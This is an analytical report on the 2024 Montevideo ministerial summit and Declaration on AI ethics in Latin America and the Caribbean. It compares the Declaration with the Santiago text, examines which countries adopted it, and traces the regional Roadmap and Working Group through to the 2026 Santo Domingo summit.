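# The October 2024 Montevideo summit and the Montevideo Declaration on AI ethics

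## How the Montevideo summit came about

On 4 October 2024, ministers and senior officials from Latin America and the Caribbean approved two texts on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) in Montevideo, Uruguay. The *Declaration of Montevideo* (2024), or Montevideo Declaration, is a political statement, and the *Roadmap for Ethical Artificial Intelligence for Latin America and the Caribbean 2024-2025* (2024) is a twelve-month work plan. This was the officials' second summit on the subject. The first, in Santiago de Chile a year earlier, started the process, and ministers' decisions at that summit led to much of what happened in Montevideo.

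### The organisers and their standard

Three bodies organised the Montevideo meeting. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, supplied the ethical standard on which the process is based. CAF, the development bank of Latin America and the Caribbean, works with UNESCO on AI policy and has written a guide for governments designing such policies. CAF (2024) reported that it was also designing ways to finance national and local AI projects. AGESIC, the agency for electronic government and the information society within Uruguay's Presidency, hosted the meeting.

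AGESIC, CAF and UNESCO were already in contact before Santiago. In August 2023, two months earlier, AGESIC held a round table as part of a review of Uruguay's national AI strategy. It wrote up the results in *Mesa de diálogo "Inteligencia Artificial"* for its own technical teams and those of CAF and UNESCO. Governments lead the regional process, while UNESCO and CAF act as technical secretary and provide technical and financial help.

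The standard is UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which combines values and principles with suggested policies and covers the whole life cycle of an AI system. According to the OECD's page on the *Declaración de Santiago*, UNESCO's member states adopted it on 23 November 2021 and carry it out voluntarily. Mediabanco reported that Gabriela Ramos, who headed UNESCO's work on the social and human sciences, told the Santiago meeting that 193 states had adopted it, or 194 with the United States.

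UNESCO's Recommendation is voluntary, so UNESCO uses the Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM) to diagnose how far a country has put it into practice. Muñoz (2024) explains in *Inteligencia artificial* that the assessment covers the country's legal, social and other capacities, and that it identifies gaps and strengths and includes a plan of action. Chile used the RAM when it rewrote its national AI policy. Radio Nuevo Mundo (2024) reported that the government gathered the views of more than 300 people this way, with workshops in six regions.

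Counts vary of how widely the region had used the RAM by the time of the summit. In November 2024 Muñoz, a former chief information officer of Colombia's government, listed thirteen countries and territories that had applied it, including Argentina, Brazil, Curaçao and Cuba. Three weeks earlier, UNESCO (2024) had reported eighteen assessments under way in the region. Both figures can be right, since some of the eighteen may have barely begun. In the Montevideo Declaration, the ministers praised the RAM and expressed interest in extending it to every country to produce a diagnosis of the whole region.

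### Santiago, October 2023

Chile's science ministry, UNESCO and CAF organised the Santiago meeting of 23 and 24 October 2023, which combined a forum on AI ethics with a ministerial summit. Twenty countries signed the resulting declaration, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Chile liderará iniciativa de gobernanza de Inteligencia Artificial en América Latina* (2023).

Aisén Etcheverry, the Chilean science minister who led the negotiations, said the timing mattered because the United Nations was due to present a proposal on AI governance by December. She said it would be historic for Latin America to join that discussion as a bloc, because the region had not been part of such conversations before. CAF's president, Sergio Díaz-Granados, also spoke of the region working as a bloc, but added that its countries were at different stages of digital maturity.

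The 2023 Santiago Declaration (*Declaración de Santiago*) expresses the same grievance. It warns that developing countries, in both their capacities and their priorities, had been absent from or poorly represented in the bodies that coordinate and govern technology worldwide. A footnote attributes this point to the UN Secretary-General's roadmap for digital cooperation. The declaration adds that Latin Americans should take part in the industry's research and development, not merely supply raw data or do manual annotation of little added value.

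The ministers credited their list of principles to UNESCO's Recommendation. It included proportionality and doing no harm, safety, fairness and non-discrimination, gender equality, accessibility, sustainability, privacy, human oversight, transparency and accountability. The ministers gave states the leading role in setting rules for AI. They said private companies, research institutions and civil society share the duty to respect human rights, and described due diligence (looking for harmful effects, then preventing or repairing them) as a minimum ethical framework, subject to each country's laws.

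The ministers were more cautious about legislation. They agreed only to begin analysing whether they needed new legal frameworks, balancing preventive regulation against the growth of a regional innovation ecosystem. They also called for monitoring of AI's effects on workers and considered it advisable to promote the sharing of computing infrastructure. They thought the region could benefit from coordinated positions aimed at autonomy in its decisions about AI.

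The ministers approved the creation of a Working Group "with a view to" an intergovernmental AI council for Latin America and the Caribbean. They elected Chile to lead the group and asked it to convene a working meeting in the first half of 2024. Each country agreed to name a focal point, an official who would represent it. The ministers agreed only to consider asking UNESCO and CAF to support the group for two years.

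The ministers created a Working Group and set no date, members or powers for a regional council. Some accounts overstated the council's status. La Región Hoy, covering the opening of the forum, wrote that the meeting would lead to a council. *Regional Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, by the Ecuadorian academic network CEDIA, listed establishing a regional council first among the resulting commitments.

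Two footnotes in the Santiago text cite an earlier Montevideo Declaration, a statement on AI and its impact in Latin America that academics issued on 10 March 2023, a year and a half before the ministers met in Montevideo. The drafters drew on it for passages about raw data and respecting cultural differences. Several other texts have the same or a similar name. Delegates to a conference of ECLAC, the UN's regional economic commission, considered a Montevideo declaration on the information society in 2022, and Iberarchivos' *Declaración de Montevideo* (2024) concerns archives. UNESCO's *Declaration adopted to transform higher education in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2024) reported a declaration on higher education made in Montevideo in December 2024. The Internet Governance Forum (2026) annexed another Declaración de Montevideo to its summary of a parliamentary summit on digital governance.

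### The Working Group under Chile

Little is recorded about what the Working Group did over the following year, and the best evidence is what it produced. There seem to be no public minutes of the meeting that Chile was to convene in the first half of 2024, so it is hard to say when or how often the focal points met.

The Roadmap describes itself as an instrument created within the Working Group. It says that the countries' focal points had prioritised its first actions. By its account, the member countries consulted one another, exchanged proposals and ranked them, then considered whether each was feasible and timely and whether technical assistance was available for it. The last criterion gave the organisations providing that assistance some influence over which actions were chosen, though there is no evidence of how much.

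In August 2024, CAF reported that a regional roadmap was in development and would be debated at the Montevideo summit. That same month, ministers at a separate AI summit in Cartagena, Colombia, used the *Declaración de Cartagena de Indias* (2024) to stress the importance of the process begun in Santiago. The version of the roadmap that went to Montevideo is dated 2 October, the day before the summit opened.

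A year after Santiago, the Working Group had agreed on a plan of work but had not written its own rules. At Montevideo the ministers resolved to "consolidate the creation" of the group and entrusted it with preparing its terms of reference. They thanked Chile for leading it so far and asked Uruguay to take over and settle its procedures. The lack of rules was not a serious failing for a first year, and agreeing on the plan was arguably the harder task, but it left the institutional work to Uruguay.

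A second working group on AI, easily confused with this one, existed at the same time. It belonged to eLAC, the digital agenda that governments in the region run with ECLAC (CEPAL in Spanish). Chile's science ministry and AGESIC coordinated it too, together with Chile's national AI centre. According to CEPAL's *Grupo de trabajo sobre Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), the group planned technical work: revising an index that compares countries' progress in AI, mapping uses of AI in the public sector, and drawing up an instrument to assess the minimum conditions for such uses. Its preparatory meeting on 13 March 2024 was therefore separate from the meeting that the Santiago ministers had asked Chile to call.

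### Two days in Montevideo

CAF's *Second Ministerial Summit on Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Latin America* describes a two-day programme. The ministers' session took up one morning, and the rest was a forum of panels and talks that the organisers planned to broadcast online.

Uruguay's vice president, Beatriz Argimón, was scheduled to open the first day. Ramos and Christian Asinelli, a vice president of CAF, would then present the second phase of their organisations' alliance for ethical and inclusive AI in the region. Two panels were to follow, the first on policy design and the second on the RAM, with officials from Argentina, Colombia, Mexico, Jamaica and Paraguay. Uruguay had also gone through the assessment, and Carolina Aguerre, a professor at the Catholic University of Uruguay, was to present the report on it before lunch. The day was to end with a panel on legislation that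 included members of the Chilean, Colombian and Uruguayan parliaments and a technology officer from the US State Department.

On the morning of 4 October the ministerial session took its business in a fixed order:

- From 10:00 to 11:45, each country would present its progress and priorities in AI, under the headings of the Roadmap.
- From 12:05 to 12:45, the officials would hear a presentation of the Roadmap and form thematic groups to carry it out.
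- From 12:45 to 13:00, they would approve the Declaration and agree on where to hold the third summit.

Fifteen minutes is too short to negotiate a declaration among this many governments, so the organisers must have expected the text to be nearly settled when the ministers met. The Roadmap is dated two days earlier, which fits with this. Any substantial negotiation probably happened among the focal points. The forum resumed in the afternoon with panels on work and on climate change. Two talks on language models took place between the panels, one about Spain's experience and one about plans for a Latin American model.

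Companies took part in two panels on the first afternoon. The first brought together start-up founders and other business people, including a regional sales manager from the chipmaker NVIDIA. The second was for UNESCO's Business Council, a group of companies promoting AI ethics that Microsoft and Telefónica co-chair. Its speakers came from Microsoft, Telefónica, Salesforce, Lenovo and GSMA, the mobile operators' association.

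UNESCO's account of this second panel, published three weeks later, confirms that all five spoke, mostly about skills. Ángel Melguizo, a UNESCO adviser, said that 70% of companies in the region faced a significant skills gap. The panel proposed a call to action for governments and companies to publicise training, support trainees with tutoring and mentoring, and connect them with jobs afterwards. The companies also offered existing tools of their own, such as Salesforce's free online training platform and a Microsoft learning centre, which may well be useful. But UNESCO reported no new commitment from any of them on how it would build or sell AI systems, the part of AI ethics where a promise would require a company to give something up. Uruguay later took up the format at home, launching a national business council on AI ethics with UNESCO's backing on 24 May 2026, according to *Uruguay a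 la vanguardia de una gobernanza ética de la IA* (Balsa, 2026).

The summit's programme, which shows only who was due to attend, listed officials from fifteen governments of the region as speakers. Etcheverry was the only one with the title of minister. The others were vice ministers, undersecretaries, agency heads and directors, which is presumably why the organisers spoke of "ministers and high-level authorities". There is less evidence from after the event. In a 2025 resolution, Presidencia de Uruguay recorded that the summit had taken place and established a regional roadmap, and that Uruguay now presided over the Working Group. Telefónica, which took part, reported in *2nd UNESCO Ministerial Summit* that high-level representatives from more than 20 countries attended. It did not name the countries, and attendance does not show that a country adopted the declaration.

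## What the Declaration resolves and who adopted it

The Montevideo Declaration has eleven preamble paragraphs and eight decisions. Nearly all of its practical content is procedural, consisting of a work plan, a group to carry it out and an annual meeting. It contains no rules on AI. The text shows fairly precisely how far these governments were willing to commit jointly in October 2024, and the limits are clearest in the preamble.

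### The preamble

The ministers open the *Declaration of Montevideo* by reaffirming the region's commitment to AI that rests on human rights, fundamental freedoms, the rule of law and democracy. They name no particular right and cite no human rights treaty, whereas at Santiago they had invoked the UN Charter, international human rights law and a series of UN resolutions. The difference matters little for states' legal duties, which do not depend on either declaration. Globethics' *Una gobernanza de la IA justa, soberana e inclusiva* (2026), a position paper with contributions from thirty civil society groups and universities, points out that the American Convention on Human Rights and the rulings of the Inter-American Court already place direct obligations on states.

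The ministers then emphasise each country's power (*potestad* in the Spanish text) to set its own policies according to its interests, priorities, domestic rules and international commitments. They qualify this with the phrase "without ignoring the importance of regional and global governance". The Santiago text mentions national priorities and domestic legislation in passing, but does not reserve national discretion as explicitly.

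The ministers also want the region's AI instruments to work together so that governments don't duplicate effort. They had reason to worry about this, since many of the same governments had issued a declaration on much the same subject in Cartagena two months earlier. In the preamble they propose continuing dialogue as the remedy, but they gave nobody the job of merging the instruments.

Lastly, the Declaration describes the Roadmap as an instrument to strengthen the region's "digital sovereignty", a phrase it does not define. The nearest equivalent in the Santiago text is a hope for autonomy and independence in decisions about the technology. Globethics and its co-signatories, who prefer the term "technological sovereignty", divide it into four measurable parts: regional computing infrastructure, independent capacity to audit AI systems, training and keeping skilled people, and use of the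 RAM as a common diagnosis. The Declaration praises the RAM and has headings for talent and infrastructure, but it does not cover audits.

Calling the region sovereign is also in some tension with each government reserving the power to go its own way. The ministers probably meant independence from foreign suppliers and rule-makers, and in that sense the two ideas can coexist. SciDev.Net's *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* (2026) reports that Federico Lecumberry, who teaches machine learning at Uruguay's University of the Republic, noted that the word "sovereign" was missing from the declaration the third summit approved in June 2026.

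### The eight decisions

In their first two decisions, the ministers approved the Roadmap and listed its five priority areas: regulation and governance, skills and jobs, vulnerable groups, the environment (including climate change), and infrastructure. They approved it as a tool for strengthening dialogue between governments and building the capacity to use AI. In the preamble, they describe the challenges it covers as guidelines for public policy. The governments' only commitment on the Roadmap is a general one to keep working on it.

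The third decision gives the Working Group a lasting role. In both the English and Spanish versions, the dialogue is "permanent" but the meetings are only "periodic", with no frequency given. The group has to write its own terms of reference, coordinate the work under the Roadmap and propose revisions to the Roadmap. The ministers did not settle who may join, how the group votes or whether it can decide anything by itself.

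The countries then made the ministerial summit an annual event to discuss regional AI policy and check progress on the Roadmap, although the third summit did not take place until twenty months later. The fifth decision acknowledges the work of the focal points and commits the countries to coordinate with other regional initiatives, including eLAC and Red GEALC, the network of e-government authorities. This commitment applies only "where appropriate", which gives the countries wide discretion.

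The ministers made two of their weightier decisions in paragraphs of thanks. In the first, they thanked UNESCO and CAF for offering to continue as technical secretary, which amounts to accepting the offer, since no separate clause appoints them. The next paragraph hands leadership from Chile to Uruguay without setting a term. On paper, there is a small overlap between the group's task of writing its terms of reference and Uruguay's task of determining "procedural aspects", though with Uruguay in the lead, the same officials could presumably handle both. The eighth decision thanks the hosts and organisers.

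### What changed after Santiago

The Santiago text is longer than the Montevideo one. Between the preamble and the decisions, ministers at Santiago made eleven proclamations about policy, on subjects such as law, work, education, data and investment. The Montevideo text has no equivalent section, and most of these subjects appear at Montevideo only as headings of the Roadmap, if at all.

| Subject | Santiago, October 2023 | Montevideo, October 2024 |
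|---|---|---|
| Legal frameworks | Agreement to begin analysing the need for new ones | Each country's power to set policy; "Governance and Regulation" as a Roadmap area |
| Ethical principles | Long list, credited to UNESCO's Recommendation | General commitment to human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
| Companies | Due diligence as a minimum ethical framework | No mention |
| Work | Monitoring of AI's effects on workers as a priority | "Talent and future of work" as a Roadmap area |
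| Computing infrastructure | Sharing it is advisable | "Infrastructure" as a Roadmap area |
| Working Group | New group, with a council as its aim | Forum for permanent dialogue, terms of reference to follow |
| Intergovernmental council | Stated aim | No mention |
| Meetings | One working meeting in the first half of 2024 | Annual summit and periodic meetings of the group |
| Leadership | Chile | Uruguay |
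| UNESCO and CAF | Possible request for two years of support | Technical secretary, with no end date |
| Other regional bodies | General call for synergies | eLAC and Red GEALC by name |

The Montevideo Declaration sets out a firmer process than the previous year's Santiago Declaration, but has less substance. The ministers withdrew nothing from the earlier text. They called the Santiago summit a milestone and credited its declaration with laying the foundations, so its principles presumably still stand for the countries that signed it.

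The largest change from the *Declaración de Santiago* is that the Montevideo text never mentions the intergovernmental council. In Santiago the ministers named it twice, in the opening paragraph and in the decision that created the Working Group, which was supposed to lead to the council. The opening of the *Roadmap for Ethical Artificial Intelligence for Latin America and the Caribbean 2024-2025* also gives the Working Group as the result of Santiago and leaves out what the group was for. Neither the organisers nor anyone else seems to have published an explanation.

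The ministers may have postponed the council because a group without terms of reference was not ready to become one. Some governments may have objected to a new standing body, which would fit the preamble's emphasis on national power. Or the ministers may have decided that a lasting Working Group and a yearly summit could do the same work at lower cost. Postponement looks less likely now than it did in 2024. OECD's *Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026), a summary of the text from the third summit, describes the Working Group as a permanent coordination body and again provides for annual summits, but does not mention a council.

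The practical loss may be modest. At Santiago the ministers gave the council a single purpose, to strengthen the region's AI capacities within the framework of UNESCO's Recommendation, and did not propose a regulator. But a council would have had higher standing than a working group of focal points and might have found it easier to speak for the region abroad, which was one of the reasons for starting the process.

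### Legal weight

The Declaration is not legally binding. It has no ratification procedure, date of entry into force or sanctions, and governments do not have to report on what they have done. It has no budget, and the only funding it mentions is financial assistance from UNESCO and CAF, with no amount specified. The ministers set no rules for AI developers and, unlike at Santiago, do not mention companies.

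The European Union's AI Act shows what a binding text can contain. *Gobernanza global de la IA* (González Mama, Pérez Aledda and Palacios, 2025), a study for a free-expression centre at the University of Palermo in Buenos Aires, sets out the Act's main duties. The Act bans certain practices, including social scoring and some kinds of manipulation. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout a system's life, keep technical documentation and automatic logs, and ensure human oversight. Authorities can take products off the market and fine companies that break the rules.

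Muñoz, writing for Spain's Fundación Carolina six weeks after the summit, compared the regional declarations with the AI Act, the OECD's AI principles and UNESCO's Recommendation. He found that their ethical principles broadly agree, but that they differ in structure, institutions and the ability to implement them. He described the Latin American initiatives as mainly "declarative and non-binding" and said the region has no specialised institutions to supervise compliance. The initiatives also tend to lack concrete technical specifications and robust verification methods. He thought the region put more weight on inclusion and digital skills than on risks related to transparency and ethics.

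His comparison needs some care because two of the three frameworks, the OECD's principles and UNESCO's Recommendation, are also voluntary. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), an analysis of international AI instruments, describes the Recommendation as a political commitment addressed to governments, with only ethical guidance for private companies. Only the EU's framework has more legal force than the Montevideo Declaration, and the EU has a legislature and an executive, while the Montevideo process has a working group. The Declaration lacks the detail of the OECD and UNESCO texts. The OECD set out five principles for those who build and use AI and told a committee to write guidance on applying them.

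González Mama and colleagues object that the OECD's principles present parts of human rights protection as voluntary commitments, when states already have a legal duty to respect those rights. This is a better argument against voluntary texts than their lack of fines, and it also applies to Montevideo, where the ministers pair human rights with each country's freedom to set policy and provide no way of checking either. Globethics and its co-signatories want governments to turn the existing frameworks into binding instruments. They ask for a monitoring body, regular reports by states, a rule against lowering existing safeguards, and bans on uses such as mass biometric surveillance. But they also count the Santiago and Montevideo declarations among the region's strengths, so they treat them as something to build on.

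The argument for a voluntary text begins with the differences between these countries. Muñoz cites the 2024 edition of the Latin American AI index, which sorts countries into pioneers, adopters and explorers. Of the fifteen countries that the OECD associates with the Montevideo Declaration, three are pioneers (Brazil, Chile and Uruguay), six are adopters and five are explorers. Curaçao, the fifteenth, does not appear in his list. A single set of duties would have been trivial for some of them or impossible for others. Muñoz therefore recommends building institutions and technical skills before adopting complex regulation in full. He suggests learning through regulatory sandboxes, where companies and regulators test new systems together for a limited time. The governments also differ widely in their politics. The OECD's list includes Cuba, El Salvador and Uruguay, and a commitment to democracy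 that suits all three cannot be very specific.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI provides a little evidence on what happens when the text is binding. The treaty is open to countries outside Europe, and Argentina, Mexico and Peru took part in the negotiations. González Mama and colleagues listed its signatories as of February 2025, and none was Latin American. The treaty had opened for signature only five months earlier, so this does not prove much. Although the treaty is binding, they judged its language vague and noted that states can choose whether to extend most of its obligations to private companies.

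There is a good argument for making the Declaration voluntary, but it does not explain everything the text leaves out. Governments can include a sum of money, a reporting schedule or a paragraph about companies in a non-binding text. The equally voluntary Santiago text included the last of these.

### Which countries adopted it

It is hard to say who adopted the Declaration. The circulating text refers only to "the countries gathered" at the summit and has no names or signatures. The summit programme provided for approving the text but did not mention signing it. At Santiago, by contrast, the ministers wrote of "signing countries", and Radio Nuevo Mundo named all twenty.

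The best available list of adopting countries is in the OECD's *AI initiatives from The United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization*, an entry in its database of AI policies. It names fifteen: Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Cuba, Curaçao, Ecuador, El Salvador, Honduras, Jamaica, Mexico, Panama, Paraguay, Peru, the Dominican Republic and Uruguay. The list may be incomplete, because the OECD introduces it with "Countries include". It could also be a list of countries present rather than of countries that approved the text, because the sentence before it repeats the Declaration's opening words about the ministers who gathered in Montevideo. UNESCO, CAF and AGESIC do not seem to have published a list of their own. Telefónica counted more than twenty countries in attendance, which suggests either that the OECD's list is partial or that some delegations attended without adopting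 the Declaration.

Thirteen of the fifteen countries the OECD lists had also signed at Santiago. Curaçao and Panama are new, and seven Santiago signatories are missing from the list. The countries named in the *Declaración de Cartagena de Indias para la Gobernanza* (2024) in August and the speakers in the Montevideo programme, CAF's *Second Ministerial Summit on Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), help to put these changes in context.

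| Country | Santiago signatory, 2023 | At Cartagena, August 2024 | Government speaker on Montevideo programme | On OECD's Montevideo list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Costa Rica | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Guatemala | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Suriname | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Saint Lucia | Yes | No | No | No |
| Saint Vincent and the Grenadines | Yes | No | No | No |
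| Venezuela | Yes | No | No | No |
| Curaçao | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Panama | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Guyana | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Four of the seven missing countries attended the Cartagena meeting in August, so their governments were evidently still interested in regional talks on AI. Saint Lucia, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Venezuela appear in none of the three records from 2024, so they may not have travelled to Montevideo. The cost of sending a delegation is a plausible reason for the small island states.

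Argentina is the hardest case. César Gazzo Huck, its undersecretary for information technologies, was due to speak on the first day's panel on the RAM. Argentina had already applied the RAM, and it adheres to the OECD's voluntary AI principles. None of this suggests that its government opposes voluntary texts on AI ethics as such.

A month later, however, Argentina alone refused to sign a declaration by the heads of the G20 countries' parliaments. Buenos Aires Times' *Argentina refuses to sign G20 statement on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) presented this as a refusal to endorse "transparent" and "ethical" regulation. The evidence does not support inferring Argentina's position at Montevideo from this refusal, because parliamentary leaders were involved in November, while executive officials represented countries at Montevideo. According to González Mama and colleagues, the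 parliamentary declaration dealt broadly with a just world and a sustainable planet, so Argentina may have objected to something other than AI. Argentina may have declined to adopt the Montevideo Declaration, its delegate may have lacked the authority to approve it, or the OECD may just have left the country off its list. Guyana's absence from the list is also unexplained, although it had a speaker on the programme.

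## The roadmap and the working group that carries it out

The Roadmap 2024-2025 is the easiest of the summit's results to check because, unlike the Declaration, it has deliverables and a deadline. The ministers approved eleven deliverables under five lines of action and set a general deadline of twelve months, or about October 2025. The deliverables are modest, and the plan depends heavily on UNESCO and CAF.

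### The eleven products

The numbering in this table comes from the *Roadmap for Ethical Artificial Intelligence for Latin America and the Caribbean 2024-2025*.

| Line of action | Product | Planned content |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and regulation | 1.1 Governance models and evolution of regulation | Map of the region's AI rules and governance mechanisms, for use in later roadmaps |
| Governance and regulation | 1.2 Methodology for regulatory proposals | Method for drafting AI rules and supervising compliance, plus annual progress reports |
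| Governance and regulation | 1.3 Coordination on AI and disinformation | Subgroup of national institutions, with a focus on elections |
| Skills and work | 2.1 Framework for AI literacy | Reference framework of skills for national digital literacy strategies |
| Skills and work | 2.2 AI for leaders and decision makers | Cycle of workshops for government officials |
| Vulnerable groups | 3.1 Women in AI | Regional exchange on gender and AI, plus a practical guide for policymakers |
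| Vulnerable groups | 3.2 Racism and discrimination in public security | Regional study of bias and of AI applications in this field |
| Environment | 4.1 Best practices on disasters and the environment | Practical guide to AI for disaster resilience, conservation and energy |
| Environment | 4.2 Environmental risks of AI | Study of water use, electricity and emissions, with ways to reduce them |
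| Infrastructure | 5.1 Demand for high-performance computing | Regional study of present and potential demand |
| Infrastructure | 5.2 Data governance for training algorithms | Guidelines for national policies that respect privacy and copyright |

Nine of the eleven products are documents, mostly studies and guides. The other two are the subgroup on disinformation and the workshops for officials. No product commits a government to pass a law, buy a computer or stop using a system. That is a reasonable scope for one year's work by a group with no budget of its own, but the governments could complete the whole plan without changing how anyone in the region uses AI.

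The study on racism and discrimination probably carries the most political risk. Police forces belong to the state, so the researchers would be examining the conduct of the governments that asked for the study. They are to consider how gender, ethnicity and socioeconomic status combine to make people vulnerable.

To justify its line on skills, the roadmap cites a 2020 OECD study, which estimated that more than 25% of the region's jobs were at risk of automation, compared with an OECD average of 14%. The roadmap notes that this figure leaves out any new jobs that AI creates. The figure also predates the generative systems discussed elsewhere in the roadmap, so it is a poor guide to which jobs are exposed now.

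### Regulation, disinformation and computing

The method for drafting AI regulation suits a region where each government wants to write its own rules. Countries would share a way of designing proposals and supervising compliance, but could adopt different rules. UNESCO and CAF would help any country that asked for support in applying the method. The roadmap sets one limit, that AI regulation "must be fully compatible with international human rights law", which is firmer than anything in the Declaration.

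The same product includes annual reports on how the region is using tools such as the RAM and UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment, a companion method for examining the effects of particular AI systems. These reports would be the closest substitute for the reporting duty that the Declaration lacks. They would show how widely countries had adopted the tools, but not necessarily whether the tools had made any difference.

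To address disinformation, the Roadmap called for a subgroup of the national institutions involved, which would exchange good practices and develop joint initiatives against AI-amplified disinformation, especially around elections. The Roadmap did not name the institutions, which could include electoral authorities and media regulators. This is one of the few places in the Roadmap where governments would act together rather than only use the same guide.

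The drafters wanted a computing study because the region had low investment, limited use of cloud computing and few computing centres, according to the 2023 edition of the Latin American AI index. Researchers would estimate current and potential demand for high-performance computing (large clusters of processors that work on one problem together) and list existing regional initiatives. They would also examine what countries need in order to share a set of centres, and how those countries could pay for it.

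### From proposal to endorsement

The procedure for all eleven products has five steps:

1. The focal points propose products and rank them.
2. Ministers and high-level authorities approve the list at a summit.
3. Subgroups take up the lines of action. The countries agree on a timetable that fixes each product's scope, its intermediate milestones and the parties involved, with a limit of twelve months unless they decide otherwise.
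4. The Working Group reviews progress every six months and revises the Roadmap.
5. The next summit endorses the results and the revised plan.

The English version calls the reviews "biannual", which some readers take to mean every two years. The Spanish text, *Hoja de Ruta de Inteligencia Artificial Ética para América Latina* (2024), uses *semestral*, which means every six months. The roadmap made one exception to the deadline from the start, for the recommendations on data governance. A footnote says they will need more than twelve months but gives no new date.

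UNESCO and CAF are to provide money as well as expertise, but none of the products has a budget, a lead country or a named author. The two organisations and the consultants they hire presumably do most of the research and writing, while national technical teams comment on the work and adapt it. One stated purpose of the Roadmap is to "guide and prioritize" what UNESCO and CAF contribute, so it is partly a list of requests from the governments to the two organisations.

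The roadmap's weak point is follow-up. Governments are to publish their AI policies and projects in UNESCO's online observatory on AI ethics, but nobody has to publish the six-monthly reviews. The procedure also has no step for dealing with late or abandoned products. Follow-up therefore depends on the next summit, where ministers would at least have to look at a list of what was finished.

### What became of the products

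According to the OECD's summary, ministers at the third summit said the first Roadmap had enabled progress in developing "regional instruments" for AI governance. The summary does not identify these instruments or give dates for them.

UNESCO and CAF do not seem to have published a methodology for regulatory proposals under that name. The closest thing is a 2026 UNESCO policy brief for lawmakers, by a researcher named Gutiérrez, on nine emerging approaches to AI governance. Sistemas de Algoritmos Públicos, a research project at the Universidad de los Andes in Colombia, used the brief to frame a session on AI regulation in the region. Panellists discussed bills and decrees, the influence of the EU's AI Act and the difficulty of putting rules into practice. The project also maintains a database of AI regulation in Latin America and the Caribbean, which had reached version 3.1 by 2026.

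The brief and the database partly overlap with products 1.1 and 1.2, and legislators looking for examples may find them useful whoever commissioned them. But they probably shouldn't be counted as deliveries, because there is no sign that either came out of the Roadmap. Gutiérrez also wrote the brief for lawmakers worldwide, whereas the ministers had wanted a method fitted to the region's circumstances.

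The computing study is much better documented, and the records begin before the Roadmap. In September 2023, a month before the Santiago summit, CAF (2023) announced an agreement with the Multilateral Cooperation Center for Development Financing to carry out pre-investment studies for a network of AI computing centres, starting with Chile and the Dominican Republic. CAF's *Prefeasibility and Project Design Study for High Performance Computing Centers* then invited consulting firms with supercomputing experience to bid for the work.

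CAF published the tender conditions in July 2024 and answered bidders' questions on 1 August. CAF's *Informe de Aclaratoria* (2024), which contains the answers, describes two stages:

- The first stage is regional. The consultants measure current demand, project future needs over 20 years and survey the computing capacity that already exists.
- The second stage is national. They prepare technical and investment proposals for centres in four countries: Chile, the Dominican Republic, one more country in South America and one more in the Caribbean.

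CAF gave the consultants eight months to produce ten reports. It left most technical choices to them, including whether to use commercial cloud services. It expected the centres to serve a range of users, and asked for both a financial analysis and an assessment of wider social costs and benefits. When one bidder suggested studying demand in countries with heavy use, such as the United States and Japan, CAF left the method open but replied that the results had to apply to Latin America and the Caribbean.

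The regional stage closely resembles product 5.1, which ministers approved about two months later. No public document seems to connect the two, but the most likely explanation is that the focal points put a study CAF was already commissioning into the Roadmap. That would fit their rule of choosing products for which technical assistance was available. It was also a sensible way to plan without money. But the Roadmap may have added little here, since CAF would probably have paid for the study anyway.

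If CAF signed a contract in the autumn of 2024, the consultants should have finished by mid-2025, within the Roadmap's deadline. The bank does not seem to have published their results. It may have shared them only with the governments concerned, which would be normal for investment proposals but less so for a regional estimate of demand.

It is unclear whether anyone delivered the other eight products. It would be wrong to count them as failures, because officials can hold workshops, meet in a subgroup or circulate a guide among focal points without publishing anything. The governments could settle the question with a one-page list, and the third summit was the obvious occasion to release one.

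### Uruguay's presidency and the late summit

Uruguay led the Working Group from October 2024 until June 2026. The clearest evidence of its presidency comes from two travel authorisations. Prosecretaría de la Presidencia de la República (2025), an office of Uruguay's Presidency, approved a trip to UNESCO's global forum on AI ethics in Bangkok in June 2025. The travellers were Daniel Mordecki, AGESIC's executive director, and Virginia Pardo, who headed its information society division. One reason the office gave was Uruguay's leadership and coordination of the group.

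A year later, Prosecretaría de la Presidencia de la República (2026) authorised Pardo to attend the Santo Domingo summit, approve the new roadmap on Uruguay's behalf and take part in the handover. The organisers paid for the flight and lodging, so Uruguay had to pay less than 300 dollars for daily allowances and insurance. If they offered every delegation the same, travel costs would have kept few countries away.

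Neither authorisation mentions a six-monthly review, a subgroup or the terms of reference that the Working Group was supposed to write. These omissions aren't surprising, since the documents are about plane tickets, but they leave the group's internal work under Uruguay almost as obscure as it was under Chile.

Within days of the Montevideo summit, Diario Digital's *Soluciones digitales éticas liderarán el encuentro regional* (2024) reported that the 20 participating countries had unanimously chosen the Dominican Republic to host the next summit. OGTIC, the Dominican government's office for information and communication technologies, was to organise it.

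On 15 September 2025, Dominican Today's *Santo Domingo to host regional summit on AI ethics in October 2025* (2025) gave the dates of the third summit as 2 and 3 October, almost exactly a year after Montevideo. The summit instead opened on 25 June 2026, nearly 21 months after the second one closed. The organisers do not seem to have announced or explained the postponement.

Since the October dates were still in place in mid-September, the change probably came less than three weeks before the opening. A logistical problem or an unfinished text could explain that. OGTIC also changed directors between the two summits. Bartolomé Pujals held the post in October 2024 and Edgar Batista held it in June 2026. There is no evidence that the change of director caused the delay.

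The delay mattered because the procedure's final step depends on the summit. The first Roadmap's twelve months ended in October 2025, and for more than eight months afterwards the region had no current plan and no ministerial meeting to review the old one. The Working Group may have kept working on unfinished products during that time.

### Santo Domingo, June 2026

More than 20 countries took part in the third summit and approved the Santo Domingo Declaration with a Roadmap for 2026-2027. At the close, the Dominican Republic took over the presidency of the Working Group for 2026-2027, according to DiarioDigitalRD's *República Dominicana liderará agenda regional de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Setting a term is an improvement on Montevideo, where ministers gave Uruguay the presidency without one.

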